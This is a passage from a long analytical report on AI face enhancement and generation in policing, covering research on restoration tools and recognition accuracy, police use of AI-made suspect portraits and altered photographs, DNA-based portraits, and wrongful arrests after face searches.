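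| CFR-GAN | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| CFR-GAN, then CodeFormer | 77.8% | 68.7% |
| CFR-GAN, then CodeFormer, on failures only | 92.8% | 84.4% |

Only the last row is encouraging. ArcFace had failed on 30,535 line-ups, and treating those with CFR-GAN and CodeFormer corrected 9,749 of them (31.9%). A small change can be enough, because in failed line-ups the right person's picture scored on average only 0.05 below the closest stranger's. But the same treatment also made ArcFace fail on line-ups it had got right. Norman and Farid put this loss at 60%, although their own table implies about 17%. If 60% of successes had failed, overall accuracy would have dropped to about 39%, not 77.8%. Their figures for FaceNet are consistent, with the treatment correcting 42.1% of failures and turning 21.5% of successes into failures.

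An investigator who wants to restore only the failures doesn't know which they are, so Norman and Farid trained a program to predict them from features such as lighting, sharpness and head angle. Its predictions of failure were right 91.6% of the time, but it caught only 51.8% of the failures.

The paper presents 92.8% accuracy as the result of using this program, but that figure assumes that restoration rescues 31.9% of all ArcFace's failures (89.5 + 0.319 × 10.5 ≈ 92.8), which would require a predictor that never missed one. In the trial of the real predictor, restoration rescued 221 of 3,178 correctly flagged failures and spoiled 31 of 292 successes flagged by mistake, a net gain of 190 line-ups. If these came from the 48,965 pictures set aside for testing, as the numbers suggest, accuracy rose by about 0.4 percentage points instead of 3.3.

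### Why the results disagree

Enhancement can only rescue a match that would have failed, and it can only spoil one that would have succeeded. Let *a* be the share of faces that the software matches unaided, *r* the share of failures that enhancement rescues, and *l* the share of successes that it spoils. Enhancing everything then changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*r* − *al*

For FaceNet, *a* is 0.73, *r* is 0.421 and *l* is 0.215, which gives the loss of 4.3 points that Norman and Farid observed. With the same *r* and *l* but the starting accuracy of 29.1% that Ugail and colleagues reported, enhancement would raise accuracy by almost 24 points. It would break even at a starting accuracy of about 66%. The rates would change on worse pictures, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that a tool can help on terrible photographs and do harm on decent ones.

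The two teams also enhanced different pictures. Ugail and colleagues redrew the single damaged photograph, as an investigator would redraw the picture of an unknown person. Norman and Farid left the starting photograph alone and redrew the six faces in the line-up, including the five lookalikes. They noticed that CFR-GAN blurred skin texture and made faces more uniform, which could make a lookalike more similar to the starting photograph. The loss they measured might have been smaller or larger if they had redrawn only the starting photograph.

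Whether enhancement helps also depends on the recognition system. Adding CodeFormer after CFR-GAN raised FaceNet's accuracy by ten points but lowered ArcFace's by almost three. A police force therefore can't assume that an enhancement tool that worked with one recognition system will work with another.

Both teams used web photographs, and the pictures that Ugail and colleagues repaired had artificial damage. Das, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance*, instead filmed people indoors with a security camera and photographed them separately in good conditions. Blur, caps, turned heads and half-closed doors obscured the faces in the camera pictures. The software then looked for the closest match for each of 1,581 camera pictures among sharp photographs of 130 people. Without enhancement, it identified the right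 person 62.60% of the time.

| Tool | As supplied | Tuned on artificial damage | Tuned on real camera pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiSA-SR | 64.77% | 67.81% | 3.23% |
| TSD-SR | 64.45% | 70.08% | 33.33% |
| CodeFormer | 57.69% | 59.20% | 40.20% |
| RestoreFormer++ | 59.46% | 67.49% | 62.75% |

Before tuning, two of the four tools slightly improved recognition and two made it worse, including CodeFormer, which Norman and Farid had used. The best result after tuning was a gain of 7.5 points, or about 118 more correct answers. This gain may be overstated, because the published counts suggest that the people in the test also appeared in the training pictures.

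Tuning on real camera pictures went badly because the tool had no sharp version of the same picture to compare its output with as it learned. Researchers have that version when they damage a photograph themselves. With real footage, they have only another photograph of the person, taken at a different moment and angle, so the tool learns to make changes unrelated to the damage. This is one reason developers keep using artificial damage, even though it makes the test easier.

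*Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (dos Santos, Laroca and colleagues, 2026) used five surveillance pictures of each of 90 people, with each face reduced to 16 × 16 pixels. Software using AdaFace ranked the right person first for 31.11% of these reduced pictures. GFPGAN, a popular restoration tool, lowered that to 17.78%, while SR3, a diffusion model, raised it to 46.00%. The team's own method reached 52.22%, but it also drew on other poor pictures of the same person, so some of the detail it added came from real images. GFPGAN did help on celebrity photographs, where it raised first-place matches from 11.80% to 19.80%.

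An investigator may not have an unenhanced picture to start from, because some surveillance cameras enhance faces automatically. For *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 5,004 faces from three widely used cameras that do this in poor conditions. They asked 100 people to rate the pictures, partly on whether the faces contained unnatural or invented content. The raters could spot an odd-looking eye, but they had no sharp photograph to check whether a natural-looking eye was accurate.

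### Likeness falls as the picture gets worse

Even if enhancement helps most on bad pictures, a tool has to invent the most detail in the very worst ones, as PULSE showed. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) measured how well current commercial models preserve a person's likeness when restoring damaged pictures. The researchers blurred, shrank or darkened clean photographs to a mild, moderate or severe degree, asked the models to restore them, and used ArcFace to compare each result with the clean photograph. Similarity fell as the damage increased, and fell faster at the severe end.

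Across the restoration tests, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 averaged 0.67 and another commercial model, NB2, averaged 0.71. In pictures that the models generated or edited, GPT-Image-2's average fell from about 0.71 for large faces to 0.56 for faces less than a tenth of the picture's height, as faces in security footage often are. NB2's average fell from about 0.70 to 0.49.

GPT-Image-2's score fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 after four successive edits, such as turning the head or changing the background, because each edit built on the mistakes of the one before. Someone who asks a chatbot to sharpen a suspect's face, then to turn him towards the camera and remove his sunglasses, is likely to get a face that looks less like the real man's with each request.

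Ren and colleagues work for Phota Labs, which sells a remedy that they tested in the same study. The remedy stores a profile built from clear photographs of the person, and it raised the restoration average to 0.81 with both models. Because it needs reference photographs, it cannot help identify an unknown suspect.

### What the tests leave out

Norman and Farid's six-face line-up always includes the right person. The test shows how often a system ranks a lookalike above that person, but not how high the closest face scores when all six belong to strangers. A tool that made all faces look more alike might slightly improve accuracy in the line-up while giving strangers much higher scores, which would raise the risk of false accusation. Das and colleagues' test has the same limitation, and they leave false match rates to future work.

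*Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (Cheng, Zhu and Gong, 2018) had already reported this gap in a benchmark of real surveillance faces. Searches were much harder when the person was not guaranteed to be in the gallery than when they were. The super-resolution tools of the time did not help.

dos Santos and colleagues come closest to filling the gap, because they also compared pictures of different people. For the tiny surveillance faces, a same-person pair outscored a different-person pair 81.5% of the time without enhancement, 78.9% with GFPGAN and 91.4% with SR3. So the better tool did more than push all the scores up. It separated people. But this figure averages over all thresholds, including lenient ones that no careful police force would use, and a system can do well on it while missing most matches at a strict threshold, as the eyes-only model for masked faces did.

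Another approach is to control the risk of missing the right person by changing how many candidates the software returns. Siddiqui and Rafi (2026), in *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)*, built a system that returns a short list for a clear picture and a long one for a doubtful picture. The length of the list is

*K* = κ*u*, rounded up

where *u* is the software's estimate of its own uncertainty about the picture and κ is a multiplier that stays the same for every search. To set κ, Siddiqui and Rafi run *n* searches whose answers they know, count the share that miss the right person, and add a safety margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2*n*), where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. They choose the smallest κ that keeps the total below the target. With 1,000 searches and a δ of 10%, for example, the margin is 3.4 percentage points, so a target of 5% allows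 only 1.6% of the trial searches to miss.

On film stills, the system needed a list of about ten pictures to meet the 5% target. On surveillance pictures it needed 227, and denoising only reduced that to 226. With a weaker recognition model, denoising cut the list from 409 pictures to 388. Switching to the stronger model shortened the list far more than denoising did.

The guarantee covers only the risk of missing the suspect, and it assumes that he is in the gallery and that later searches resemble those in the trial. A longer list, such as one of 226 pictures, makes police less likely to overlook him but may also include more innocent people.

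### Do enhanced faces help people?

In many of the cases described so far, a person rather than a program looked at the enhanced face. Velan, Fontani and colleagues (2022) ran the closest direct test of this in *Does Deep Learning-Based Super-Resolution Help Humans With Face Recognition?*. They shrank photographs of 30 celebrities to 20 × 20 or 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them eightfold, either by bicubic interpolation or with one of two generative tools. Volunteers then tried to name each celebrity. Each volunteer saw half the faces in each form and no face twice.

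The generative versions looked much better, but the 126 people in the final analysis recognised them no more often than versions made with simple interpolation, which had an average advantage of 0.9 percentage points. Results varied greatly between faces. The generative version raised recognition of Bruce Willis by 32 points but lowered recognition of Hillary Clinton, whom it made look younger, by 25. Tommy Lee Jones's redrawn face looked convincing, but the tool had altered his eyes and mouth, and recognition fell by 14 points. Velan and colleagues suggest that such tools smooth away the distinctive features people use to recognise a face. Three of the four researchers worked for Amped Software, which sells forensic video software.

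Comparing a blurred stranger with mugshots is harder than recognizing a celebrity, whose face is familiar. *Forensic Facial Comparison*, a review of the field, puts the minimum width for identifying a face seen from the front at 10 to 16 pixels if the viewer knows the person and 20 if not. Heavy pixelation can cut even trained people's accuracy by up to half. *Enhancing CCTV* showed that averaging several pictures of the same person helps.

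No controlled study seems to have tested whether a *generated* face helps or misleads people who are matching strangers. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) describes an experiment that could be adapted to test this. Participants see a sharp reference photograph beside a poor one, with 5 to 30 pixels between the eyes, and judge whether the two show the same person. Giving some participants a redrawn version of the poor photograph would answer the question, provided that enough of the pairs showed lookalikes. The study should also record participants' confidence, since a sharp portrait could make them surer without making them more accurate.

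### Altered pictures and witnesses' memories

When a witness compares an altered picture with their memory of a suspect they saw in person, the picture might change that memory. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a set of 24 pictures. After an unrelated task, a quarter of them saw the same pictures again, a quarter AI-edited versions, a quarter AI-generated videos of the originals, and a quarter videos made from the edited versions. The researchers then asked what had been in the first set.

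People who saw videos of edited pictures reported 2.05 times as many false memories as those who saw the originals again, and were 1.19 times as confident in them. When the edits had changed people rather than objects or surroundings, 45.3% of the video group's reported memories were false. But the researchers had altered the pictures on purpose, for example by adding soldiers to a scene, and did not ask anyone to pick a face out of a line-up.

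Police composites, the portraits that artists or software make from a witness's description, are a closer parallel. Witnesses who see a misleading composite sometimes later choose an innocent person who resembles it, although some large experiments have found no effect. An enhanced portrait could be more persuasive because it looks like a photograph and seems to come from the camera. Nobody appears to have tested what happens when a witness sees an enhanced portrait before a line-up.

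## Police departments that publish AI-made faces (2025–2026)

During the hunt for Charlie Kirk's killer, a Utah sheriff posted a Grok portrait that the sheriff had probably found online. Other police officers have made such pictures themselves. In Arizona, a sketch artist has used ChatGPT to make drawings based on witnesses' memories look like photographs. Officers in Texas, North Carolina and New Zealand have used AI on real photographs, and police in North Carolina and New Zealand later took the pictures down. The Arizona pictures are harder to judge because police had no photograph to work from.

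### Goodyear's photograph-like sketches

In April 2025 a man grabbed a 14-year-old girl by the arm near an elementary school in Goodyear, a suburb of Phoenix, and tried to pull her away. She escaped, and her parents called 911, according to Forensic Magazine's *Police Use AI to Generate Image of Suspect Based off Witness Statements*. Police then published a lifelike AI-generated picture of a man with a thick brown moustache and glasses pushed up on his forehead. In late November they published another, of a man in a beanie whom they suspected of firing a gun in a residential area. Both pictures carried a disclaimer that they were AI-generated and did not depict a real person.

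The department's sketch artist, Officer Mike Bonasera, made both. A spokesperson told Phoenix New Times (*Goodyear police are using AI for suspect sketches. Experts have doubts*) that Bonasera still interviews the witness and draws the face by hand, and that AI "just sharpens the final product". Bonasera's own account suggests that the program does more. He told Clark, in *Goodyear PD uses AI for suspect sketches*, that he asks it to make the man older, his eyes less blue or his chin wider, until the witness says "that's the guy". Witnesses therefore see several faces drawn by ChatGPT before they approve one.

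Bonasera thinks this helps witnesses describe people more precisely, and he may be right about some features. The man in the November picture looks surprised because the witness kept mentioning that expression, according to PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects* (2025). An artist with a pencil would need much longer to draw five different versions of a chin.

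His main argument is that most people now ignore a pencil drawing. *Ariz. Police Department Using Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images to Help Catch Suspects* (2025) quotes him telling The Washington Post that the April picture brought a "deluge of tips". In the week of its release, he had mentioned only a few leads, as McFarland (2025) reported in *Goodyear is one of the first police departments to use AI*. When reporters asked in December 2025, both cases were still open and neither picture had led to an arrest.

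Before using the method on an open case, Bonasera tried it on old sketches of people whom police had since arrested. The results impressed him, his chief and the county attorney, according to Gov1's *Ariz. PD uses AI to enhance suspect sketches*. This test was easy to pass because Bonasera could compare each portrait with a face he already knew, and some of the arrests may have happened because the sketch was unusually good. A stricter test would measure whether strangers could pick the suspect out of photographs of similar-looking men more often with the AI portraits than with the pencil drawings. The department did not immediately answer Phoenix New Times' questions about what research it had done beforehand.

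Clark's television report included a demonstration that started from an elementary school art class's drawing of her. A child's drawing records very little of a face, so any further likeness in the finished portrait had to come from luck or from the instructions of someone who knew what she looked like. When the subject is an unknown attacker, only the witness can give those instructions.

The first suspect also looked strikingly like Bonasera. A day before releasing that picture, the department had posted AI-generated action figures of its officers, and Phoenix New Times printed Bonasera's beside the suspect's picture. The resemblance may be a coincidence, or ChatGPT may tend to draw white men with moustaches in a similar way. If ChatGPT does, part of the suspect's face came from that tendency and not from what anyone saw.

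### Altered photographs in Texas, North Carolina and New Zealand

In January 2026, police in League City, Texas, published an altered booking photograph of a woman charged with organised retail theft. Jail staff had taken a blurry picture, and an officer sharpened it with Canva, a design program, for press releases and Facebook. Sergeant Jason Gray said he had meant only to make it clearer (Shay, 2026, *League City police to review policies*).

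Police knew who this woman was, so the altered picture could not lead them to the wrong name. But a shop worker who had seen the thief might not recognise her from it, and someone who resembled the altered face might attract suspicion. Police also use booking photographs as reference pictures in later face searches and line-ups, so an altered one would do more damage in police records than on Facebook.

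The woman was still in jail when Shay's report appeared, so taking a second photograph would probably have solved the problem. The department had no rules on AI. It promised to review its practices, starting by retraining jail staff to take sharp pictures.

The Martin County case in North Carolina is closer to the Utah one, because the sheriff's office did not know who it was looking for. In September 2026 it posted an AI-altered image to help identify people connected to a break-in at a motor speedway. The office took the image down, and Sheriff Drew Robinson announced that his office would stop using AI to enhance photographs of suspects (Weston, 2026, *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*). His officers lose little by this, because they can still crop and brighten a picture, enlarge it by interpolation and post several frames of the same person.

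On 16 September 2026, police in Auckland, New Zealand, posted an AI-altered photograph of an officer and three music-shop workers with a bass guitar that police had recovered more than three years after its theft. The post described it as a Fender worth NZ$4,299, but the guitar in the picture had the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, and commenters pointed out that a Squier bass costs about $600. News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), an AI-written summary of reporting by the broadcaster RNZ, says that the shop's manager asked what had happened and learned that the guitar had looked too blurry, so police had used AI to improve it.

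Police deleted the post and admitted that a staff member had broken their processes by using AI "to enhance the focus of the photo". They also called the photograph genuine, which was true of the scene but not of the logo. RNZ asked for the original and how much AI had changed it. Until police answer, nobody outside the force can tell whether AI also changed the four people's faces.

Unlike League City, New Zealand police already had rules. According to a presentation by Andrew Chen, their generative AI policy was approved on 10 March 2025 and requires staff to complete training first and remain accountable for what they use. Staff must also label AI output and name the tool, unless there is an operational reason not to. A month after the guitar post, Pennington (2026), in *Police say they're assessing how to use emerging technology*, reported documents showing that police had broken their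 own safeguards several times in 2024 and 2025 while using generative AI in investigations. A labelling rule is also easy to break by accident, because an officer who thinks he has only corrected a photo's focus may not realise that the rule applies.

Guitar players caught the mistake because the logo did not match the bass's price. The error did not harm the case because police had traced the bass through the serial number in an online listing. A stranger's face has no equivalent of a serial number to check, and people who have never met him cannot tell if his nose is wrong.

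Officers can miss such changes even when they have the real objects in custody. In the summer of 2025, an officer in Westbrook, Maine, asked ChatGPT to add a police badge to a photograph of seized drugs, according to The Star's *US police say they mistakenly posted AI-generated drug seizure photo on Facebook* (2025). The program also redrew the lettering on the packages and removed some of the packaging. When people on Facebook noticed the gibberish text, the department insisted it was real and suggested that whoever made the packaging had used AI. It apologised after comparing the two pictures, according to the Miami Herald's *Police apologize after using AI-altered photo to boast about Maine drug bust*.

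The Westbrook officer had not asked for any enhancement. Vancouver police also wanted only a small edit in June 2026, when they used software to remove the names of accused people from a photograph of drugs and cash. After the label "made with AI" drew criticism, police told CTV News, they replaced the image with the original, cropped to leave out the names.

### What a pencil drawing leaves open

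Suppose a witness remembers a white man in his forties with a thick moustache and a hoodie. An artist can draw the moustache firmly and suggest the rest with a few light strokes. A photorealistic image also needs specific ears, skin texture, eye colour and hairline, so ChatGPT fills in any the witness did not describe. Viewers cannot tell which details the witness remembered.

Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, told Phoenix New Times that one good thing about a sketch is that "it's sketchy". Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union said that people are skeptical of a drawing but may be overconfident about something that looks like a photograph. He was more worried about a face with six subtle errors than about pictures that are obviously wrong. An innocent man might share several of those invented features, and the real suspect might have none of them.

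According to Gov1, Bonasera has acknowledged concerns that a lifelike picture might make police seem more certain than they are. The disclaimer addresses only part of this problem, because it states that a computer made the picture but not which features matter. The words "does not depict a real person" are also confusing in an appeal to find a real person. Police could publish the pencil drawing beside the AI version and list the features the witness described.

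Composites were unreliable long before AI. In a 2005 experiment by Charlie Frowd and colleagues, volunteers looked at a photograph of a celebrity for a minute and helped make a composite two days later. Other people correctly named only about 3% of the composites. Artists' sketches did best, at about 8%. The problem was the volunteers' memory, and a more realistic drawing style cannot restore a feature that a witness has forgotten.

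Making a composite may also affect the witness's memory. Gary Wells, Steve Charman and Elizabeth Olson found, also in 2005, that people who had built a face with composite software were less likely to pick the right person out of a line-up afterwards. They were no more likely to pick an innocent person when the culprit was absent, and later research has not always found that building a composite makes witnesses less accurate. None of these studies used lifelike AI faces. Witnesses in Goodyear study such faces closely and adjust them until one feels right, so they may remember the final picture instead of the person they saw.

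A single error in a published face could produce what look like two separate pieces of evidence. If someone reports a neighbour who looks like the face, and the witness who approved that face then picks the neighbour out of a line-up, the tip and the identification seem to support each other. But both could come from the neighbour's resemblance to the picture. Line-ups include other people, known as fillers, to catch a witness who is guessing. They give less protection here because police found the neighbour through the picture, so the fillers probably look less like it than he does.

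AI could cause a different problem if police used it to make lineup fillers. Curt Carlson, a psychologist at East Texas A&M University, worries that a witness shown a real suspect's photograph among artificial faces might choose the suspect just because he looks different from the rest. In September 2026 his team won a $100,000 grant to test this with eye-tracking glasses, according to SmarterArticles' *Too Average to Be Real* (2026).

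### What extra tips are worth

The argument that AI-made faces bring in more tips is worth taking seriously, because a sketch can't help if nobody looks at it. More calls can be useful even if each one is less reliable. The figures below are invented and assume that the calls are independent.

| Picture | Calls | Chance that a call names the right man | Chance that at least one does | Calls expected to name someone else |
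|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil drawing | 10 | 3% | 26% | about 10 |
| Photograph-like, somewhat misleading | 60 | 1% | 45% | about 59 |
| Photograph-like, badly misleading | 60 | 0.3% | 16% | about 60 |

In the second row, police are more likely to find the suspect with the lifelike picture than with the drawing, although each call is only a third as likely to be right. In the third row, they are less likely to find him. With six times as many calls, the lifelike picture is no better than the drawing once each call is about a sixth as likely to be right.

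In both of those rows, detectives also have six times as many innocent people to look into. The harm to those people depends on what police do next. Goodyear's officers say the pictures only generate leads and are not grounds for arrest. If they keep to that, most of the people reported may never learn of it. But police rules don't bind callers, and a neighbour who has recognised a face may also tell other people.

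Two cases are too few to say yet which row Goodyear is in, and a count of calls is not enough. The department would need to record how many callers named someone, how many of those people it ruled out and, if it ever makes an arrest, whether any caller had named the person arrested. It could also choose at random between a pencil drawing and a lifelike picture for each appeal, although a small department might need many years to collect enough cases.

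### Naming the dead and finding fugitives

A generated face is much safer when it shows someone who has died. CBS News' *Sacramento County coroner uses AI-generated image to help identify unhoused man* reports that in July 2026 the coroner in Sacramento County, California, published an AI-generated image of a homeless-shelter resident who had died earlier that year, hoping that somebody would recognise him. Such an appeal accuses nobody, and a coroner can often check a suggested name against fingerprints, dental records or a relative's DNA. A wrong name could distress a family, but a proper check would correct the mistake.

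The picture is also based on better information than a witness's memory, because an examiner who has the body can see the shape of the nose and jaw, unless injury or decay has changed them. The tool estimates how the same face looked in life.

In January 2024, Delhi police were trying to identify a young man whose body they had found under a flyover. According to Indian press reports, they used AI to make a picture of him with his eyes open and put up about 500 posters. His brother recognised him, and police then found suspects by investigating the victim's life and arrested four people over the killing.

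Police in Kerala used AI to search for two known suspects, former soldiers who had been on the run since the 2006 murder of a woman and her newborn twins. Indian press reports say that police used AI to age old photographs of the men, then compared the results with pictures on social media. One of the aged images resembled a man in a wedding photograph. This led investigators to Puducherry, where both men were living under new names, and federal investigators arrested them in January 2025.

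Ageing a photograph still involves guessing, since nobody knows whether a man has lost his hair or gained weight. But the police began with real pictures of the right people, and a careful investigator could rule out a wrong match by checking the candidate against what the police already knew about the fugitives. A Goodyear detective who receives a tip can check it only against the witness's memory and any other evidence from the crime.

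The two Indian cases show that the method can work, but not how often, because police have little reason to announce a reconstruction that nobody recognised.

### IdentiFace

Some researchers want to combine witness input, blurred recordings and face search in one system. *IdentiFace* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to draw an unknown suspect's face from a very poor camera picture, a rough sketch and a written description. The witness marks any region that looks wrong and describes the change, and the model redraws only that region.

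After each round, the program searches a database for the real face most similar to the portrait and shows both to the witness. The witness can accept the result, continue from it or undo the last change. Liu and colleagues argue that witnesses find it hard to say what is wrong with a generated face and need a real one to compare it with.

They also trained the model with a penalty for drawing the wrong person:

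penalty = σ(*k*(*T* − *s*))

Here *s* is the similarity score between the generated face and the true one, *T* is the match threshold, *k* sets how sharply the penalty changes, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The penalty is close to 1 when the score is far below the threshold and falls toward 0 as the score rises above it.

IdentiFace had identity matching rates of 84% on a set of celebrity faces and 85% on a set of faces from the photo site Flickr, the highest of the methods compared. These rates are weak evidence of how well it would work with real witnesses, because the test inputs did not depend on anyone's memory. Software drew the sketches and another AI model wrote the descriptions, both from the true photographs. The camera pictures were the same photographs shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. Liu and colleagues also report trials in real-world scenarios, which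 they believe confirm that the system is practical.

Showing witnesses real faces is the riskiest part of the design. If the culprit is not in the database, every real face the witness sees belongs to an innocent person whom the software chose for resembling a partly invented portrait. In a line-up, police know that a witness who picks a filler has made a mistake. IdentiFace shows one real face per round, and a witness who accepts it has named a suspect. A face that the witness rejects could still seem familiar in a later line-up.

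Researchers could measure this risk by having volunteers watch a staged crime, then use the system a few days later with a database that leaves out the culprit. The share of volunteers who accepted a match anyway would be the false match rate relevant to people in the database.

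## Altered and computer-drawn faces in police database searches

Years before researchers built IdentiFace, New York detectives were searching police databases with faces that were partly or wholly someone else's. In April 2017, a security camera filmed a man reportedly stealing beer from a CVS. His face was pixelated and partly hidden, and the face recognition system returned no useful candidates. A detective thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so the team searched with a sharp photograph of Harrelson instead. They picked a man from the results who seemed to match the one in the video, and officers eventually arrested him. Georgetown Law describes the case in *Clare Garvie (L’15) of the Center on Privacy & Technology*, which announces a May 2019 report by Garvie, a researcher at the center.

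### Faces edited by hand

Garvie worked from thousands of pages of police records, which the center had sued to obtain. The records describe several ways detectives repaired bad probe images. When a suspect's mouth was open, they searched Google for a Black male model and pasted the model's lips over it. They replaced closed eyes with open ones, and mirrored half a face to make a whole one. In one case they built a left cheek and an entire chin with an editing tool that copies pixels from elsewhere in a picture. They also used modelling software that turned a face towards the camera and filled the gaps using the measurements of an average face.

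Like newer tools, the software had built-in assumptions about what faces look like, though much cruder ones. The pasted lips were worse because they came from one particular stranger. A face recognition system scores the stranger's mouth and the suspect's brow together, so a high score may depend heavily on the mouth.

Detectives made these edits because mugshots usually show a neutral face looking straight ahead, and a system may score a grimacing suspect as unlike his own mugshot. In one New York example, a suspect's eyes were turned to the side and the search found nobody. After detectives pasted in eyes that faced the camera, the search produced a possible match, though the match was not necessarily correct. New York police made 2,878 arrests after face searches between October 2011 and April 2017, but their figures do not show how many of those searches used an edited picture.

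At least half a dozen US police departments also allowed searches with witness sketches. Scott Klum and colleagues at Michigan State University tested such searches in 2013 with a commercial system and a gallery of 10,000 faces. The system returned 200 candidates per search, and the right person was among them for 4.1% of artists' sketches and 6.7% of software composites. Picking 200 faces at random would have included the right person 2% of the time.

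### Portraits drawn from DNA

Some computer-drawn faces are based on DNA rather than a picture or a memory. Parabon NanoLabs, a Virginia company, analyses DNA from a crime scene, predicts what the person it came from looks like and draws a face, which it calls a Snapshot. In 2020, a detective in California's East Bay Regional Park District Police Department asked to have a Snapshot run through face recognition software, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

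WIRED's *Cops Used DNA to Predict a Suspect's Face*, published in January 2024, reports that nobody outside the agencies knows whether the search took place. The request went to a regional intelligence centre, which did not answer WIRED's questions. Its director said in 2021 that the centre runs a search whenever it receives a request, so it probably ran this one. WIRED reports that the search would have violated Parabon's terms of service, but such terms bind the customer, and analysts at another agency may never have seen them.

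A laboratory can usually tell blue eyes from brown using DNA, because eye colour depends heavily on a short stretch of one chromosome. It can also estimate hair colour, skin colour and ancestry, with varying confidence. Face shape is much harder to predict. It is strongly inherited, as identical twins show, but a great many genetic differences each shift it slightly, and researchers have found only some of them. EFF goes further, writing that scientists have affirmed that nobody can predict face shape from DNA, and that no one has independently audited Parabon's process.

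A portrait drawn from DNA must show a nose and a jaw even if the DNA does not determine their shape. The safest guess is then close to the average for the person's sex and ancestry. Suppose the culprit is one of 10,000 men in a gallery with the same ancestry and colouring, and the portrait contains no other information about him. A list of the 50 most similar faces would include him in about one search in 200. Every list would contain at least 49 innocent men, chosen because their faces are fairly typical.

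Police in Edmonton, Canada, published a portrait made by the company Parabon on 4 October 2022, hoping to identify the man who had committed a violent sexual assault in 2019. According to the police account quoted by Narcity, Parabon predicted his ancestry, eye, hair and skin colour, freckling and face shape, then drew him as he might look at 25 with a body-mass index of 22. The age and build were assumptions, and police warned in their statement, preserved in the AI Incident Database, that he might be older or heavier, or have facial hair.

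CTV News' *EPS wants to keep using DNA phenotyping but add an oversight process* calls the resulting picture a generic image of a Black man. It could not show the more distinctive things police knew about the suspect, who was about 5 feet 4 inches tall and spoke with an accent. After accusations of racism, police removed the picture within 48 hours and apologised. The chief said they should not have sent out a generic photo. The city's police commission gave the force 30 days to propose outside oversight but did not ban the technique.

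Global News' *Edmonton police apologize after concerns raised over release of DNA phenotyping* (2022) reports that police had described the portrait as a "last resort". An Edmonton detective pointed out that police could test the DNA of anyone the public named, which would rule out an innocent man. This was a better safeguard than most detectives have when they publish a face, but it would clear him only after someone had reported him as a rapist and police had asked him for a sample.

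Edmonton police chose the method partly because other forces had obtained leads from it, according to the Edmonton Journal's *EPS rethinks use of DNA phenotyping technology*. Parabon's best-known figure is weak evidence that the method produces leads. Forensic's *Police Apologize for Use of DNA Phenotyping in 2019 Cold Case* credits Parabon's Snapshot with helping to identify more than 235 persons of interest, but the Edmonton Journal gives almost the same number, over the same period, for the company's genetic genealogy service. Genetic genealogists look for the suspect's relatives in DNA databases and work through the family tree. If the figure counts those cases, it is not evidence of how well the portraits resemble anyone.

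Face recognition is more useful in a cold case when police already know who they are looking for. Forensic's *DNA, Facial Recognition Track Down Suspect in 1991 Kidnapping, Murder* (2026) describes a search for a named suspect who had disappeared and taken another identity. An analyst in Scottsdale, Arizona, matched a photograph of him to one under his new name in a transportation department's database. Unlike a Snapshot, the photograph showed the suspect's actual face.

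### From a match to an arrest

A wrong name from a face search can lead to an arrest even if nobody has altered the picture. In August 2024 police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child in a city where he says he had never been. He sued in June 2026. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed that July, contains his allegations, which are not court findings.

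The complaint gives no indication that police used a generative tool, or any enhancement, on the picture they searched with, so the case shows only what can happen after a search produces a name.

In November 2023 a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach asked a girl under twelve whether she wanted to leave with him. The next day an officer used his phone to photograph the security footage as it played on the restaurant's computer. The man's face was small, partly in shadow and turned to one side in the photographs. The ACLU believes that a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched with those photographs or similar ones. The sergeant told the investigating officer that they showed "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers.

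The 93% score does not mean there was a 93% chance that Dillon was the man, a misreading of such scores that the National Academies warned about. According to the complaint, the investigating officer never learned how many candidates the search had returned or what they had scored. The complaint doesn't identify the program, but the ACLU of Florida had said it was the statewide system run by the Pinellas County sheriff, whose office has since said that its results are never "matches".

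Police then put Dillon's photograph among five others and showed them to the restaurant's manager. She had seen the suspect several times and wrote that she was "100% percent sure" it was Dillon. Her certainty was weaker evidence than many investigators would have thought, because the search had selected Dillon for his resemblance to the suspect and police had then chosen the other five to look like Dillon.

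A line-up is weaker evidence when police found the suspect through face recognition, because an innocent suspect found that way is likely to look like the culprit. Suppose, for illustration, that witnesses pick the culprit 70% of the time when he is in the line-up, and pick an innocent suspect 5% of the time when police found him by means unrelated to his face. A pick then multiplies the odds that the suspect is guilty by 14. If witnesses pick an innocent lookalike found by face recognition 50% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.4. The ACLU counts fifteen known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a mistaken face search. In more than half of them, a witness had picked the wrong person from a set of photographs.

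The investigating officer had other evidence, most of it favourable to Dillon. The complaint compares what the officer knew with what he told the judge who signed the warrant.

| What the officer knew | What the warrant application included |
|---|---|
| The manager called the suspect a "regular customer", and Dillon lived over 300 miles away | Neither fact |
| Dillon had denied it by phone and described a scar from his hairline to his nose | Nothing about the call |
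| Licence plate cameras had recorded neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county over three days | Nothing about the check |
| The pictures were poor | The "93% match" |
| The manager had been busy and had not heard all that the man said to the girl | That her description of the suspect was similar to the girl's |

The licence plate check was weak evidence, because cameras miss cars and a man can travel in someone else's. The distance was much stronger evidence, because few people regularly drive 300 miles to eat at a McDonald's. Police could also have looked for the man in older footage, where his face might have been clearer. The ACLU believes that he ordered through the restaurant's app, which would have left a name or a payment record. According to the complaint, police never asked for either, and never showed the girl any photographs.

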